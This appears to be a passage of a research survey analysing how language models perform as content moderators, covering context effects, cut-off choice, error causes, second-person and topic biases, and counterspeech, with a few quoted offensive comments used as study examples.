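For the two Claude models, the figures before each arrow also cover comments that start a thread, so the comparison is approximate. Sonnet's figures come from a 5% sample.

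A second set of raters saw the parent comments for about 9,900 of the replies and called only 1.2% toxic. Under the original labels, from crowd raters who hadn't seen the parents, the figure was 7.2%. Haiku, shown the same parents, flagged 30.4%, so its extra flags probably weren't abuse that the original raters missed for lack of context. Context seems to have made people flag fewer replies and Haiku flag more, although differences between the two sets of raters could explain part of the drop. People judged comments more harshly in context on Wikipedia, but this result suggests they don't always do so.

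Many of Haiku's wrongful flags were on replies in arguments where both the reply and its parent comment addressed someone as "you". Haiku flagged half of the permitted replies of this kind that were deep in a thread. It may be mistaking signs of an argument for signs of abuse, in which case showing it the parent comment gives it more of those signs.

The parent comment can also make real abuse look milder. Showing it to Haiku raised the share of toxic replies caught from 65% to 73% when the parent was civil, but only from 68% to 69% when the parent was toxic, perhaps because an insult stands out less beside another insult. This is a worrying weakness for a moderator, since many fights consist of people trading insults.

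A model may also fail to use the right context when it is in the prompt. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tested models on 2,166 combinations of images and text, using platforms' published policies. One of the tasks they did worst on was updating a decision after receiving the missing context.

### Other kinds of context

*Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) gave models a two-sentence description of the video that people were commenting on. Recall rose by 12 percentage points on average, and GPT-3.5 Turbo missed 331 fewer toxic comments. Context can therefore prevent many missed violations, even with a model from the same family that Kumar and colleagues tested. A likely reason is that a remark about "them" is hard to interpret without knowing who was in the video. However, GPT-4.1 without the description had the lowest rate of wrongful flags, at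 3.9% of permitted comments.

Information about the author has more mixed effects. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) reports that adding names and user handles generally improved both precision and recall for older models. *Words Like Knives* (2025) gave three models a conversation and then a backstory about the relationship between the speakers. The conversation helped all three recognise harmful remarks. But when the backstory portrayed a speaker unfavourably, Llama and Gemini judged that person's remarks more harshly than human raters did. A favourable backstory did not improve results, and the researchers suspect that it led models to excuse harmful remarks. If a platform put a user's past violations in the prompt, the model might likewise flag harmless comments because of who wrote them.

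Language models can also write the context themselves, which would save moderators the work. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested this and looked for correct decisions that became wrong when the background was added. It found both missed violations and wrongful flags. Background text sometimes made a hateful post seem merely descriptive, so the classifier let it through. In another case, someone had warned that becoming a "groyper", a member of a far-right movement, ruins people's lives. The classifier judged the warning correctly without context, but marked it as hateful when given a long explanation of what groypers believe.

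## GPT-4 rating toxic comments: what 200 mistakes had in common

In the other half of their 2023 study, Kumar and colleagues replaced the subreddits' rules with a single definition of toxicity and tested GPT-4 as well as GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, so their scores are again mostly of historical interest. But the researchers also sorted 200 of GPT-4's mistakes by cause, and the results show how much the choice of a single number affects which mistakes a model makes.

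### Ten thousand comments and one definition

The comments came from a 2021 survey by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, described in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. In the survey, 17,280 US residents rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". For the test of language models, a comment counted as toxic if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or worse, meaning at least three of the five raters rated it that high. Kumar and colleagues drew 5,000 toxic comments and 5,000 others.

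The prompt gave each model Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to drive someone out of a discussion). The model then rated the comment from 1 to 10 and explained its rating. A rating at or above a cut-off counted as a flag.

| | Cut-off | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.5 | 66% | 68% | 61% | 0.64 |
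| GPT-3 | none given | 71% | 71% | 73% | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 73% | 70% | 81% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 73% | 71% | 78% | 0.75 |
| Gemini Pro | 8 | 70% | 64% | 86% | 0.74 |

(The paper's summary lists GPT-3.5's cut-off as 7, but the figures match those it gives elsewhere for 6.)

All four language models beat Perspective, though the comparison is probably a little unfair to it. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had used Perspective's scores to choose the comments, and they took half of them from the range between 0.5 and 0.8, where people disagreed most in a pilot. The set therefore contains unusually many comments with borderline Perspective scores.

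GPT-4 did hardly better than the much older GPT-3, which Kumar and colleagues suggest may be a sign of a plateau. Another possible explanation is disagreement among the people who labelled the comments. Raters disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments in the full survey. The pilot's agreement figures average about 72% when weighted by the number of comments from each range of scores. Agreement between raters isn't the same as accuracy, but it suggests that a model scoring 73% was already close to the limit of what these labels could measure.

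Newer models have done better on other data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini a definition of toxicity with rules for borderline cases, and the model agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. GPT-4's 73% accuracy on a balanced set is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.46.

### Why recall was higher than on Reddit

In the balanced Reddit test, GPT-3.5 had a median precision of 83% and a median recall of 40%. On the toxic comments, every language model had higher recall than precision, meaning each made more wrongful flags than misses.

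The difference comes partly from the task. Many Reddit removals depended on a community's own rules, or on a question that GPT-3.5 wasn't shown. The toxicity raters, much like the models, judged random comments without any particular community's rules, so more of what they objected to was probably visible in the text.

The cut-off matters too. On Reddit, the model answered yes or no. In the toxicity test the researchers could choose a cut-off after seeing the ratings, and the figures they report for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro all come from a cut-off that gives the model its highest F1. Choosing a cut-off this way favours flagging, for a reason that Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out. F1 can be written as:

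F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all toxic comments)

If a comment has probability *s* of being toxic, flagging it adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, on average, 2*s* to the numerator. This raises F1 only if 2*s* is greater than the current F1, so the best cut-off is half the best achievable F1. If that is 0.75, the classifier should flag any comment with at least a 37.5% chance of being toxic, including many that are probably harmless. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best cut-off is never above 50%. A rating from 1 to 10 isn't a probability, so the formula can't determine which rating to use as the cut-off, but it shows that maximizing F1 favors flagging more comments.

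Lipton and colleagues also prove that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by flagging everything. On this balanced set, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67, which is above Perspective's 0.64 and not far below GPT-4's 0.75.

A cut-off gave the researchers much less control in the Reddit task. In an earlier version of their paper, Kumar and colleagues tried several cut-offs on GPT-3.5's 1-to-5 ratings of rule-breaking. The three middle cut-offs gave almost identical results, while the highest raised precision to 94% but cut recall to 6%.

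### Moving GPT-4's cut-off

Moving the cut-off for toxicity had a large and steady effect. This table shows GPT-4's published precision and recall, and approximate counts calculated from them.

| Cut-off | Precision | Recall | Wrongful flags | Missed violations | Missed violations as share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 95% | 3,440 | 250 | 7% |
| 5 | 71% | 78% | 1,590 | 1,100 | 41% |
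| 6 | 74% | 73% | 1,280 | 1,350 | 51% |
| 7 | 77% | 68% | 1,020 | 1,600 | 61% |
| 8 | 84% | 52% | 500 | 2,400 | 83% |
| 10 | 94% | 25% | 80 | 3,750 | 98% |

At a cut-off of 2, GPT-4 caught nearly all the toxic comments but also flagged more than two thirds of the permitted ones. At a cut-off of 10, it made very few wrongful flags but missed three quarters of the toxic comments. Between 5 and 7, the total number of errors barely changes, but the share of missed violations rises from 41% to 61%. Whether GPT-4 was too strict or too lenient in this test therefore depends on the cut-off. The earlier version of the paper reported the opposite balance in its main results, with a precision of 79% and a recall of 65%.

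The ratings don't allow very fine adjustment. Raising GPT-4's cut-off from 8 to 9 cuts recall from 52% to 27%, so about a quarter of all toxic comments must have received an 8. GPT-3.5 has the same precision and recall at cut-offs of 9 and 10, which suggests that it almost never gave a 9.

A cut-off that suits one model may not suit another. At a cut-off of 5, Gemini Pro caught 94% of toxic comments with a precision of only 59%, so a 5 from Gemini Pro meant milder toxicity than a 5 from GPT-4. A single model's ratings also depend on the scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna, rate 5,000 comments from news sites on 16 scales, and sorted the ratings into low, middle and high toxicity. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length or whether it included negative numbers, moved 29% to 40% of the comments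 into a different category. On scales centred on zero, the models appeared to treat 0 as "not toxic" although it was the midpoint. A detailed scoring rubric made almost no difference. An operator who switches from a 5-point to an 11-point scale therefore has to test for a new cut-off instead of converting the old one.

As on Reddit, precision would be much lower on live comments. If 2% of them were toxic and GPT-4's error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 20 would be correct at a cut-off of 5, and about one in four at 10. Both figures are probably too low, because ordinary comments are easier to judge than these disputed ones, but the cut-off with the best F1 here would probably still be a poor choice for removing comments automatically.

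### Leaving out the definition

Kumar and colleagues also tested a prompt that doesn't define toxicity. They used a smaller balanced set of 1,000 comments and report the results for GPT-3.5. The counts are again approximate.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Wrongful flags | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With definition | 69% | 84% | 190 | 80 |
| With definition, "step by step" | 69% | 81% | 180 | 95 |
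| No definition | 85% | 13% | 11 | 435 |

(The paper's text gives the last recall figure as 12%.)

Without a definition in the prompt, a model has to rely on the meaning of "toxic" it learned in training. For GPT-3.5, that meaning seems to have been much narrower than Jigsaw's definition, which covers comments that are merely rude enough to drive someone away. With the definition in the prompt, the model counted milder comments as toxic, so it caught far more of them but also wrongly flagged far more comments.

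This doesn't show that the definition made GPT-3.5 better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. In the larger test, with a cut-off of 10, it caught 34% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others when the prompt included the definition. Without the definition, it caught 13% and wrongly flagged about 2%. Leaving out the definition seems to have had much the same effect as raising the cut-off, which reduces both correct and wrongful flags. A lower cut-off might have made up much of the difference in recall, but the paper reports no other cut-offs for the prompt without a definition.

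A definition can also have the opposite effect. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested small open models on three hate speech datasets. Adding a definition made Llama 3 miss less hate speech but wrongly flag more harmless posts, while it made Mistral wrongly flag fewer. This is probably because each model already applies a different standard for hate speech, which a definition can broaden in one model and narrow in another.

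The content of the definition also matters. Under one version, attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions don't count as hate speech, even if they are offensive. Mistral misjudged 23% of harmless but misleading posts with that version and 35% with no definition.

### Sorting the mistakes

To explain GPT-4's remaining errors, Kumar and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of its wrongful flags and 100 of its missed violations. Two raters assigned each error a cause and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.85).

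| Wrongful flags | Share | Missed violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough language | 34% | Missed an attack | 45% |
| Model was right | 28% | Sarcasm or humour | 23% |
| Tone | 13% | Opinion | 22% |
| Sexual content | 10% | Seen as neutral | 7% |
| Stereotype | 8% | | |

With only 100 comments of each type, a share of 34% could easily be 25% or 43% in a larger sample.

Rough language means swearing or slurs in a comment that is neutral or even friendly. One such comment began "Yo n\*\*\*a" and remarked that someone wears jean shorts. The survey's raters didn't consider it toxic, but GPT-4 flagged it for "using derogatory racial slurs". It recognised an often abusive word but missed that the comment wasn't abusing anyone, a mistake that also affects reclaimed slurs. However, *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that roughly half of the wrongful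 flags by GPT-4o, a later model, were on comments without any offensive term.

The two raters agreed with GPT-4 on 28% of its wrongful flags, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5 on r/worldnews. Reddit moderators may never have seen a comment that GPT-3.5 flagged, but five people had read and rated each comment that GPT-4 flagged, so the GPT-4 cases are disagreements about what counts as toxic. A comment's label could depend on who rated it. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues found that, with other factors held constant, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others.

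GPT-4 often missed a violation because it took the comment as a joke, while the survey's raters still found it toxic. It also tended to pass opinions, especially those phrased as questions. One commenter pointed out that a seller had long had the lowest prices in the US, then asked, "Why do you think that's not beneficial?" Kumar and colleagues defend the toxic label by citing research that links rhetorical questions to conversations turning hostile. That is a weak reason for calling this particular comment toxic, and GPT-4's verdict seems at least as reasonable as the raters'. The table lists no missed violations where the model was right, so it may overstate how many were real mistakes.

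### The coach who wasn't in the conversation

The published text also attributes 47% of wrongful flags to a cause missing from its table, in which GPT-4 mistook the person a comment was about for the target of harassment. The table's five causes already add up to 93%, so this can't be a sixth. The number appears to be left over from the earlier version of the paper, whose table lists "False Target" at 47%. GPT-4 clearly made this mistake, but the share of wrongful flags it caused is uncertain. Missed violations without an explicit threat or insult are 27% in the text, but apparently correspond to the 45% for missed attacks in the table.

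The paper's example is a comment about a sports team: "Not the players bro.. Buh [sic] foolish coach". The writer is talking to "bro", perhaps another fan, and blaming the coach. GPT-4 flagged the comment because the coach would find it hurtful. But the coach wasn't part of the conversation, so the remark could hardly make him leave it, and "bro" has little reason to leave either. Calling someone foolish is disrespectful, which is one part of Jigsaw's definition. GPT-4 seems to have applied that part without assessing whether the comment was likely to make anyone leave the discussion.

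GPT-4 made the reverse mistake with "There is hunger and illiteracy in the land. Only in Nigeria." According to the earlier version of the paper, GPT-4 passed this comment because it contained no personal attack. The survey's raters found it toxic, and Kumar and colleagues point out that it generalises about a whole country. Both errors would make sense if GPT-4 judged comments by whether they might hurt a particular person's feelings. The coach was such a person, while the remark about Nigeria singled out no one. Even so, a Nigerian reader would have more reason to leave the discussion than the person addressed as "bro".

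A prompt could deal with this by asking separately who a comment is about, whether that person is in the conversation and whether the comment is abusive. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, had people and a version of GPT-3 label Reddit threads in roughly this way, first for whether a comment targeted anyone and then for whether the target was in the conversation. Their guidelines allow an absent person to be a target, so the coach might well count. Even three experts who had trained on the guidelines agreed only moderately about whether a comment targeted anyone (a kappa of 0.58).

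In *Assessing and Refining ChatGPT's Performance in Identifying Targeting and Inappropriate Language* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2025), the model still marked 188 of 248 comments and thread titles as targeting someone, while the experts marked 136. It wrongly marked 61 and missed 9. When the researchers switched to GPT-4 and simplified the labels, missed targets became the larger problem.

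## Harmless comments flagged without any offensive word

Models commonly flag harmless comments that contain no offensive word. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, marked "Yes you are." as toxic. Studies have linked such flags to a comment's topic and to the word "you". Making models less sensitive to swearing and slurs might reduce the wrongful flags caused by rough language, which explained about a third of GPT-4's wrongful toxicity flags, but it would not address these.

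### A low error rate on a large group

In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang and colleagues took comments that human raters had judged harmless from three datasets. GPT-4o-mini sorted them by whether they contained an insult, slur or swear word. The researchers then asked GPT-4o whether each comment was toxic, yes or no, without defining "toxic".

| Dataset | With an offensive term | Wrongly flagged | Without one | Wrongly flagged |
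|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate (hate speech research) | 4,264 | 3,122 (73%) | 13,605 | 1,080 (8%) |
| SBIC (Reddit, Twitter, hate sites) | 6,462 | 2,315 (36%) | 23,457 | 1,686 (7%) |
| Civil Comments (news sites) | 1,381 | 674 (49%) | 28,619 | 1,589 (6%) |

In Civil Comments, GPT-4o was about nine times as likely to flag a harmless comment if it contained an offensive term. But harmless comments without one were about 21 times as numerous, so they received 70% of the wrongful flags. Their share was 42% in SBIC and 26% in IsHate, so the "roughly half" that the researchers report is only a loose average.

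In the Civil Comments dataset, 70% of GPT-4o's wrongful flags were on comments without offensive terms. Comments on most platforms probably look more like that dataset than like a collection of hate speech.

Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on Civil Comments with eleven models, all from 2024 or earlier. Every model had a higher false-positive rate on comments with an offensive term than on comments without one. Larger models generally had lower rates than smaller ones on both groups.

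Some of the flags counted as wrongful look correct. GPT-4 Turbo flagged "Silence would suit you better." and "doubtful any brain damage will be noticeable." Both are politely worded insults, even though the raters judged them harmless. The researchers acknowledge that the data may contain occasional labelling errors, but they don't report rereading a sample of the flagged comments to see how common these errors are.

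### Asking who might have written the comment

To find out what causes these flags, the researchers first prompted GPT to explain why the comments were toxic. The answers were generic. GPT's explanation for "Can you read?" was that the writer probably wanted to belittle someone's intelligence. The prompt also presupposed that the comments were toxic, so GPT was almost bound to give a reason.

They then tried a less direct method, on three models:

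1. They collected wrongful flags on comments of fewer than ten words without an offensive term. There were 1,210 from GPT-4 Turbo, 5,000 (the maximum they allowed) from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4,994 from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.
2. They asked the model that had flagged each comment who was most likely to have written it, and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better.", GPT-4 Turbo described someone in a heated online debate replying to another user.
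3. They used software to find the main topics in these imagined scenes, which gave 17 topics such as politics, sport and the workplace. They added eight more on race, gender and political party.
4. They measured how similar each topic was to the scene and to the original comment, using a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

If a topic is closer to the scene than to the comment, the model has added some of that topic. The "amplification index" is the share of comments for which the topic is closer to the scene minus the share for which it is closer to the comment. For example, if politics is closer to the scene for 80 of 100 wrongly flagged comments and closer to the comment for the other 20, the index is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

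This number means little alone, because the topics came from the scenes in the first place and most of them will score above zero. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure with comments that the model had correctly passed. If the index for politics was 0.30 there, the contrast would be 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, meaning that the model brings in politics more often for comments it wrongly flags. (These figures are invented.)

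Debate, conspiracy and politics had strong positive contrasts in all three models. Workplace and healthcare had weak ones, and education had a negative one. The contrasts for racial groups were mostly close to zero.

GPT-4 Turbo made fewer wrongful flags than the other two models but had the largest contrasts for debate, conspiracy and politics. Wang and colleagues conclude that more advanced models can have sharper stereotypes. This doesn't necessarily follow, because each model described scenes for a different set of comments. GPT-4 Turbo's fewer wrongful flags may have been on the more hostile comments, and most readers would imagine an argument when reading a hostile remark. Having all three models describe the same comments would help settle this.

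The scenes also don't show how a model reached its verdict. It answered yes or no in one request and invented the scene in another, so there is no evidence that the scene played any part in the first answer. The researchers acknowledge this and add that different wording could produce different scenes. Their prompt included three sample answers, about a politician, a sports show and a work meeting, which may have encouraged similar scenes.

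### Telling the model what the discussion is about

A second experiment tested more directly whether the topic affects the verdict. The researchers put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments and had the models rate them for toxicity. The wrongful flags, calculated from the published rates, were:

| Introduction to the comment | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
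| Discussion about "something", "someone" commented | 30 | 49 | 278 |
| Workplace, a colleague commented | 37 | 67 | 251 |
| Politics, a politician commented | 43 | 94 | 308 |
| Politics, a Democrat commented | 30 | 68 | 287 |
| Politics, a Republican commented | 38 | 107 | 331 |

In all three models, attributing a comment to a politician increased wrongful flags, as did changing the speaker from a Democrat to a Republican while keeping the comment and topic the same. The effects were small. The largest, for GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Republican speaker, was just over one extra wrongful flag per 100 comments.

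The topics in a model's imagined scenes are also a poor guide to how much a topic changes its verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the weakest contrasts of the three models, but its wrongful flags nearly doubled when the speaker was a politician and more than doubled when the speaker was a Republican. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest contrast for politics but gained only 13 flags.

The comments "Yes you are." and "Can you read?" have no obvious topic, so topic also can't explain why a model would flag them. Both address someone directly.

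### The word "you"

Yue found that Claude Haiku 5.5 called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". The pattern holds across the news comments in the study. This table shows the share of harmless comments flagged, by how many times they contain "you" or a related word such as "your":

| | None | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
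| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify (a trained classifier) | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| One crowd rater, judged against the others | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Haiku's flag rate rose with heavier use of "you", even among comments of similar length. Among comments in which no rater had found anything wrong, it rose from 8.3% to 42.9%. Greater length or rudeness therefore probably doesn't fully explain the increase.

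To test whether the word "you" itself affected flagging, Yue used a fixed rule to replace it with "they" or "them". Among clearly harmless comments at least two replies deep in a thread, this lowered the share Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless comments at the same depth raised the share flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

Not all of this is necessarily a mistake. Haiku stopped flagging, for example, "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child." No rater had called the comment toxic, but it is an insult, and an insult is more likely to drive someone out of a discussion when it is aimed at them than at an absent third person. Nobody rated the rewritten comments, so part of the drop could be a reasonable response to milder remarks, though that can't explain the result for the comment recommending an article.

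Rewriting also made Haiku miss more real abuse. In a sample of 60,668 comments, its false-positive rate fell from 18.8% to 15.8%, or roughly 1,700 fewer wrongful flags, and its recall fell from 65.0% to 60.7%, or roughly 200 more missed violations.

Yue also tested five open models and found the same problem as in Claude. Yue set all seven models to flag about as many comments as the crowd had, and each flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none.

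Haiku's bias varied with the platform and the question. The next table shows how much higher its false-positive rate was, in percentage points, for comments containing "you":

| Source | Asked about toxicity | Asked about the violation that raters had labelled |
|---|---|---|
| News comments (toxicity) | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Reddit (abuse) | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Reddit (hate speech) | 23.7 | 2.9 |
| Gab, a social network (hate speech) | 28.4 | 5.9 |
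| Wikipedia talk pages (personal attacks) | 16.5 | 7.8 |
| Conversations with chatbots (unsafe messages) | −0.2 | not reported |

The last column is the fairer measure for the forums. An insult that isn't hate speech may still be toxic, so some of the flags reflected in the middle column are probably correct. Asking about the specific violation reduced the bias on every forum but didn't remove it.

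In the chatbot conversations, the word "you" made no overall difference to flagging, although Haiku still flagged messages with three or more second-person words more often than messages with none. Most harmless messages at every point in these conversations address the other party, so "you" may be a weaker sign of a quarrel there than in a comment section, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

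### How wrongful flags create a false trend

On a news site, this bias mostly affects people who are talking to each other. Among harmless comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku therefore wrongly flags more comments deeper in a thread.

This matters to researchers who use such labels to study how arguments develop, as many did with Perspective. The share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. This distortion disappeared when Yue compared comments with the same number of second-person words, and rewriting "you" removed two thirds of it.

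The study's main proposition explains when a model's errors can do this. If errors are equally common everywhere in a conversation, they make a real trend look weaker but can't reverse it, provided that the model flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones. To create or reverse a trend, the errors themselves must become more or less common along the way. For the trend with reply depth, the proposition can be written as:

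measured trend = (recall − false-positive rate) × true trend + effect of wrongful flags that vary with depth + effect of correct flags that vary with depth

Haiku's recall was 65.1% and its false-positive rate was 18.8%, so the first term multiplies the true trend by the difference, 0.46. If the errors had been evenly spread, the true fall of 0.12 points would have been measured as a fall of about 0.06. The reported rise comes almost entirely from the second term, the wrongful flags.

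In a hypothetical example from Yue, 10% of comments are toxic at every depth, and a model catches 80% of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments that start a thread, and one percentage point more at each level below. The model will flag 12.5% of all comments at the top of a thread and 17.9% six replies down, so discussions will seem to become more toxic even though the share of toxic comments stays the same.

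Comparing a model with human labels on a random sample, the usual check, can easily miss this because overall agreement doesn't show where the errors fall. Even a model with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9, far better than any language model in the study, could produce a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. A standard correction for known error rates makes Haiku's result worse, because dividing the measured trend by 0.46 more than doubles the false rise, to 2.02 points.

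Comparisons between websites can also be wrong. In 74 pairs of news sites, human labels clearly showed which site had more toxic comments, but Haiku reversed the order in 16 of them.

Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not by itself toxic increased the distortion of the trend from 1.24 to about 1.50 points per level, and letting it reason at length increased it to 2.07. Yue recommends using the model to choose which comments people should label, then using those labels to correct the calculated trend. On the news comments, about 1,000 human labels were typically enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

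### Border control on TikTok

Topic had only a small effect when Wang and colleagues added it to random comments. It can matter much more when the rule concerns that topic, because permitted and violating comments share much of their vocabulary. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied hostility to immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok videos. People and models had to distinguish this hostility from criticism of immigration policy.

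Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments, answering two questions about each. Does it refer to immigrants or immigration policy? If so, does it portray immigrants negatively? A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, an open model, the same two questions, and also tried GPT-5.2 with a single question that asked for the final label. The table shows the share of comments that each labelled anti-immigrant:

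| Topic (number of comments) | People | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, two questions | Qwen3.5, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and economic competition (293) | 33% | 62% | 34% | 49% |
| Hostility to individuals (213) | 13% | 35% | 16% | 40% |
| Islam (38) | 66% | 87% | 63% | 92% |
| Border control (51) | 33% | 78% | 82% | 88% |

Splitting the question brought GPT-5.2's flagging rate close to the human rate on several topics. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that the single question let the model treat any negative comment with immigration-related words as hostile. But on Islam, where GPT-5.2 flagged about as many comments as people did, it agreed with them on only half of the comments, down from 68% with the single question.

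The second question didn't help with comments on border control. With one question, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 26 of the 51 comments, including remarks that mainly criticised politicians. One such comment asked who caused the events of 2015, when many refugees came to Germany, and another pointed out that the border had been protected before. Qwen3.5 wrongly flagged 96% with its reasoning switched off.

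The instructions may have caused some of these flags. Their list of negative portrayals includes "calls for stricter borders", so a model that follows them literally will flag a comment that only asks for tighter controls. The crowd workers had the same instructions but may have applied them more loosely. That item wouldn't explain a flag on the remark that the border had been protected before, because the remark doesn't call for anything.

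The human labels for the border comments are also not very reliable. Only 13 of the 51 comments had more than one rater, and those raters agreed little more than chance would predict. There is better evidence for the broader pattern of wrongful flags. An independent expert labelled 120 comments across all topics and disagreed with Qwen3.5 on 29. In 26 of those cases, Qwen3.5 had flagged a comment that the expert considered permitted. In notes on some of these 26, the expert described a restrictive position without clear contempt for immigrants.

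These errors can carry over into classifiers trained on a model's labels. Such training is tempting because GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 immigration-related comments in the collection for $28, while human labels for 5,000 cost $416. Hakimi and colleagues found that small classifiers trained on model labels were better overall than those trained on human labels in three of four cases. But with GPT-5.2's labels, comments about border control were about five times as common among the classifiers' wrongful flags as among the test comments, compared with about four times with Qwen3.5's labels and 2.4 times with human labels.

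The test set had only about 11 border comments, so the difference is a few wrongful flags, and leaving those comments out barely changed the overall scores. More generally, classifiers trained on models' labels were more confident in their errors than those trained on human labels. With GPT-5.2's labels, 11% to 30% of errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels. If a platform sends only uncertain cases to human moderators, the moderators will see fewer of these mistakes.

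## Quoted insults, counterspeech and reclaimed slurs

Some harmless posts contain words that a rule forbids. Suppose one member of the gardening forum writes "Only an idiot prunes roses in July", and another answers, "Please don't tell beginners that only an idiot prunes roses in July." The first member uses the insult, while the second only mentions it to object. Philosophers of language call this the distinction between use and mention. Mention also includes reporting what someone said and discussing a word as a word.

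Counterspeech (posts that challenge hateful or false claims) often repeats the claim it answers so that readers know what the writer rejects. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, compared 1,826 harmful statements with replies to them. On average, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply was 3.4 words. One reply repeats all four words of "Jews are born greedy" but calls the claim a "charge" that "arises from medieval stereotypes", so a model that relies on those four words will flag both posts.

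### Teaching GPT-4 the difference

Gligorić and colleagues asked several models whether some texts were hateful and whether others, mostly about Covid vaccines, were misinformation. Half of the texts were harmful statements and half were counterspeech, so any flag on the counterspeech was wrongful. The prompts defined hateful content and misinformation in a sentence or two and gave no instructions about quotations.

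| | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Harmful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (toxicity), hate speech | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5, hate speech | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4, hate speech | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5, misinformation | 22% | 14% |
| GPT-4, misinformation | 10% | 8% |

The hate speech percentages fit a test with 90 texts of each kind, so GPT-4 probably made only 8 wrongful flags there.

Gligorić and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. It misclassified 20% of the replies to hate speech as use, more than twice the share it had flagged as hateful. The researchers argue that this confusion causes the wrongful flags. Their evidence is good for misinformation, where GPT-4 flagged 16% of the replies it had mistaken for use and 4% of the others. For hate speech the figures were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

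GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the misinformation replies that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that didn't, perhaps because people quote the worst language word for word. However, only about 20 replies had quotation marks.

The researchers then added three things to the prompt. They explained the difference between using and mentioning hateful language, and told the model that a text isn't hateful if it only mentions such language to debunk it. They gave five short examples with the right answers. Finally, they asked the model to think step by step, deciding first whether the language was used or mentioned.

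| GPT-4 | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Harmful statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, original prompt | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| Hate speech, all three additions | 1.6% | 77.6% |
| Misinformation, original prompt | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Misinformation, all three additions | 4.2% | 89.6% |

Adding either the explanation or the examples alone lowered wrongful flags on hate speech to about 5%. The published changes are consistent with wrongful flags falling from 23 to 4 and correct flags from 67 to 65. The drop in wrongful flags is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the small drop in correct flags could be. With the same additions, GPT-3.5 made far fewer wrongful flags, but the share of misinformation it caught fell from 86% to about 63%.

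This is one of the clearer successes for added context, but the test was easy in an important respect, because the harmful statements were openly harmful and the replies were sincere. It included no hate speech disguised as quotation, and Gligorić and colleagues warn that their additions might let such posts through. The exemption also covers only people who argue against what they quote, so it leaves out someone who simply reports that a stranger shouted a slur at them.

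### Newer models and the same sentences

Researchers have repeatedly tested models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English sentences that includes counterspeech such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" Melis and colleagues found that the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 misjudged 94% of such counterspeech, although it was the best of their three models overall.

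Current models do much better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four of them on HateCheck in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each scored above 95% in balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful sentences and on permitted ones. MiniMax still wrongly flagged 27 (16%) of the 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it.

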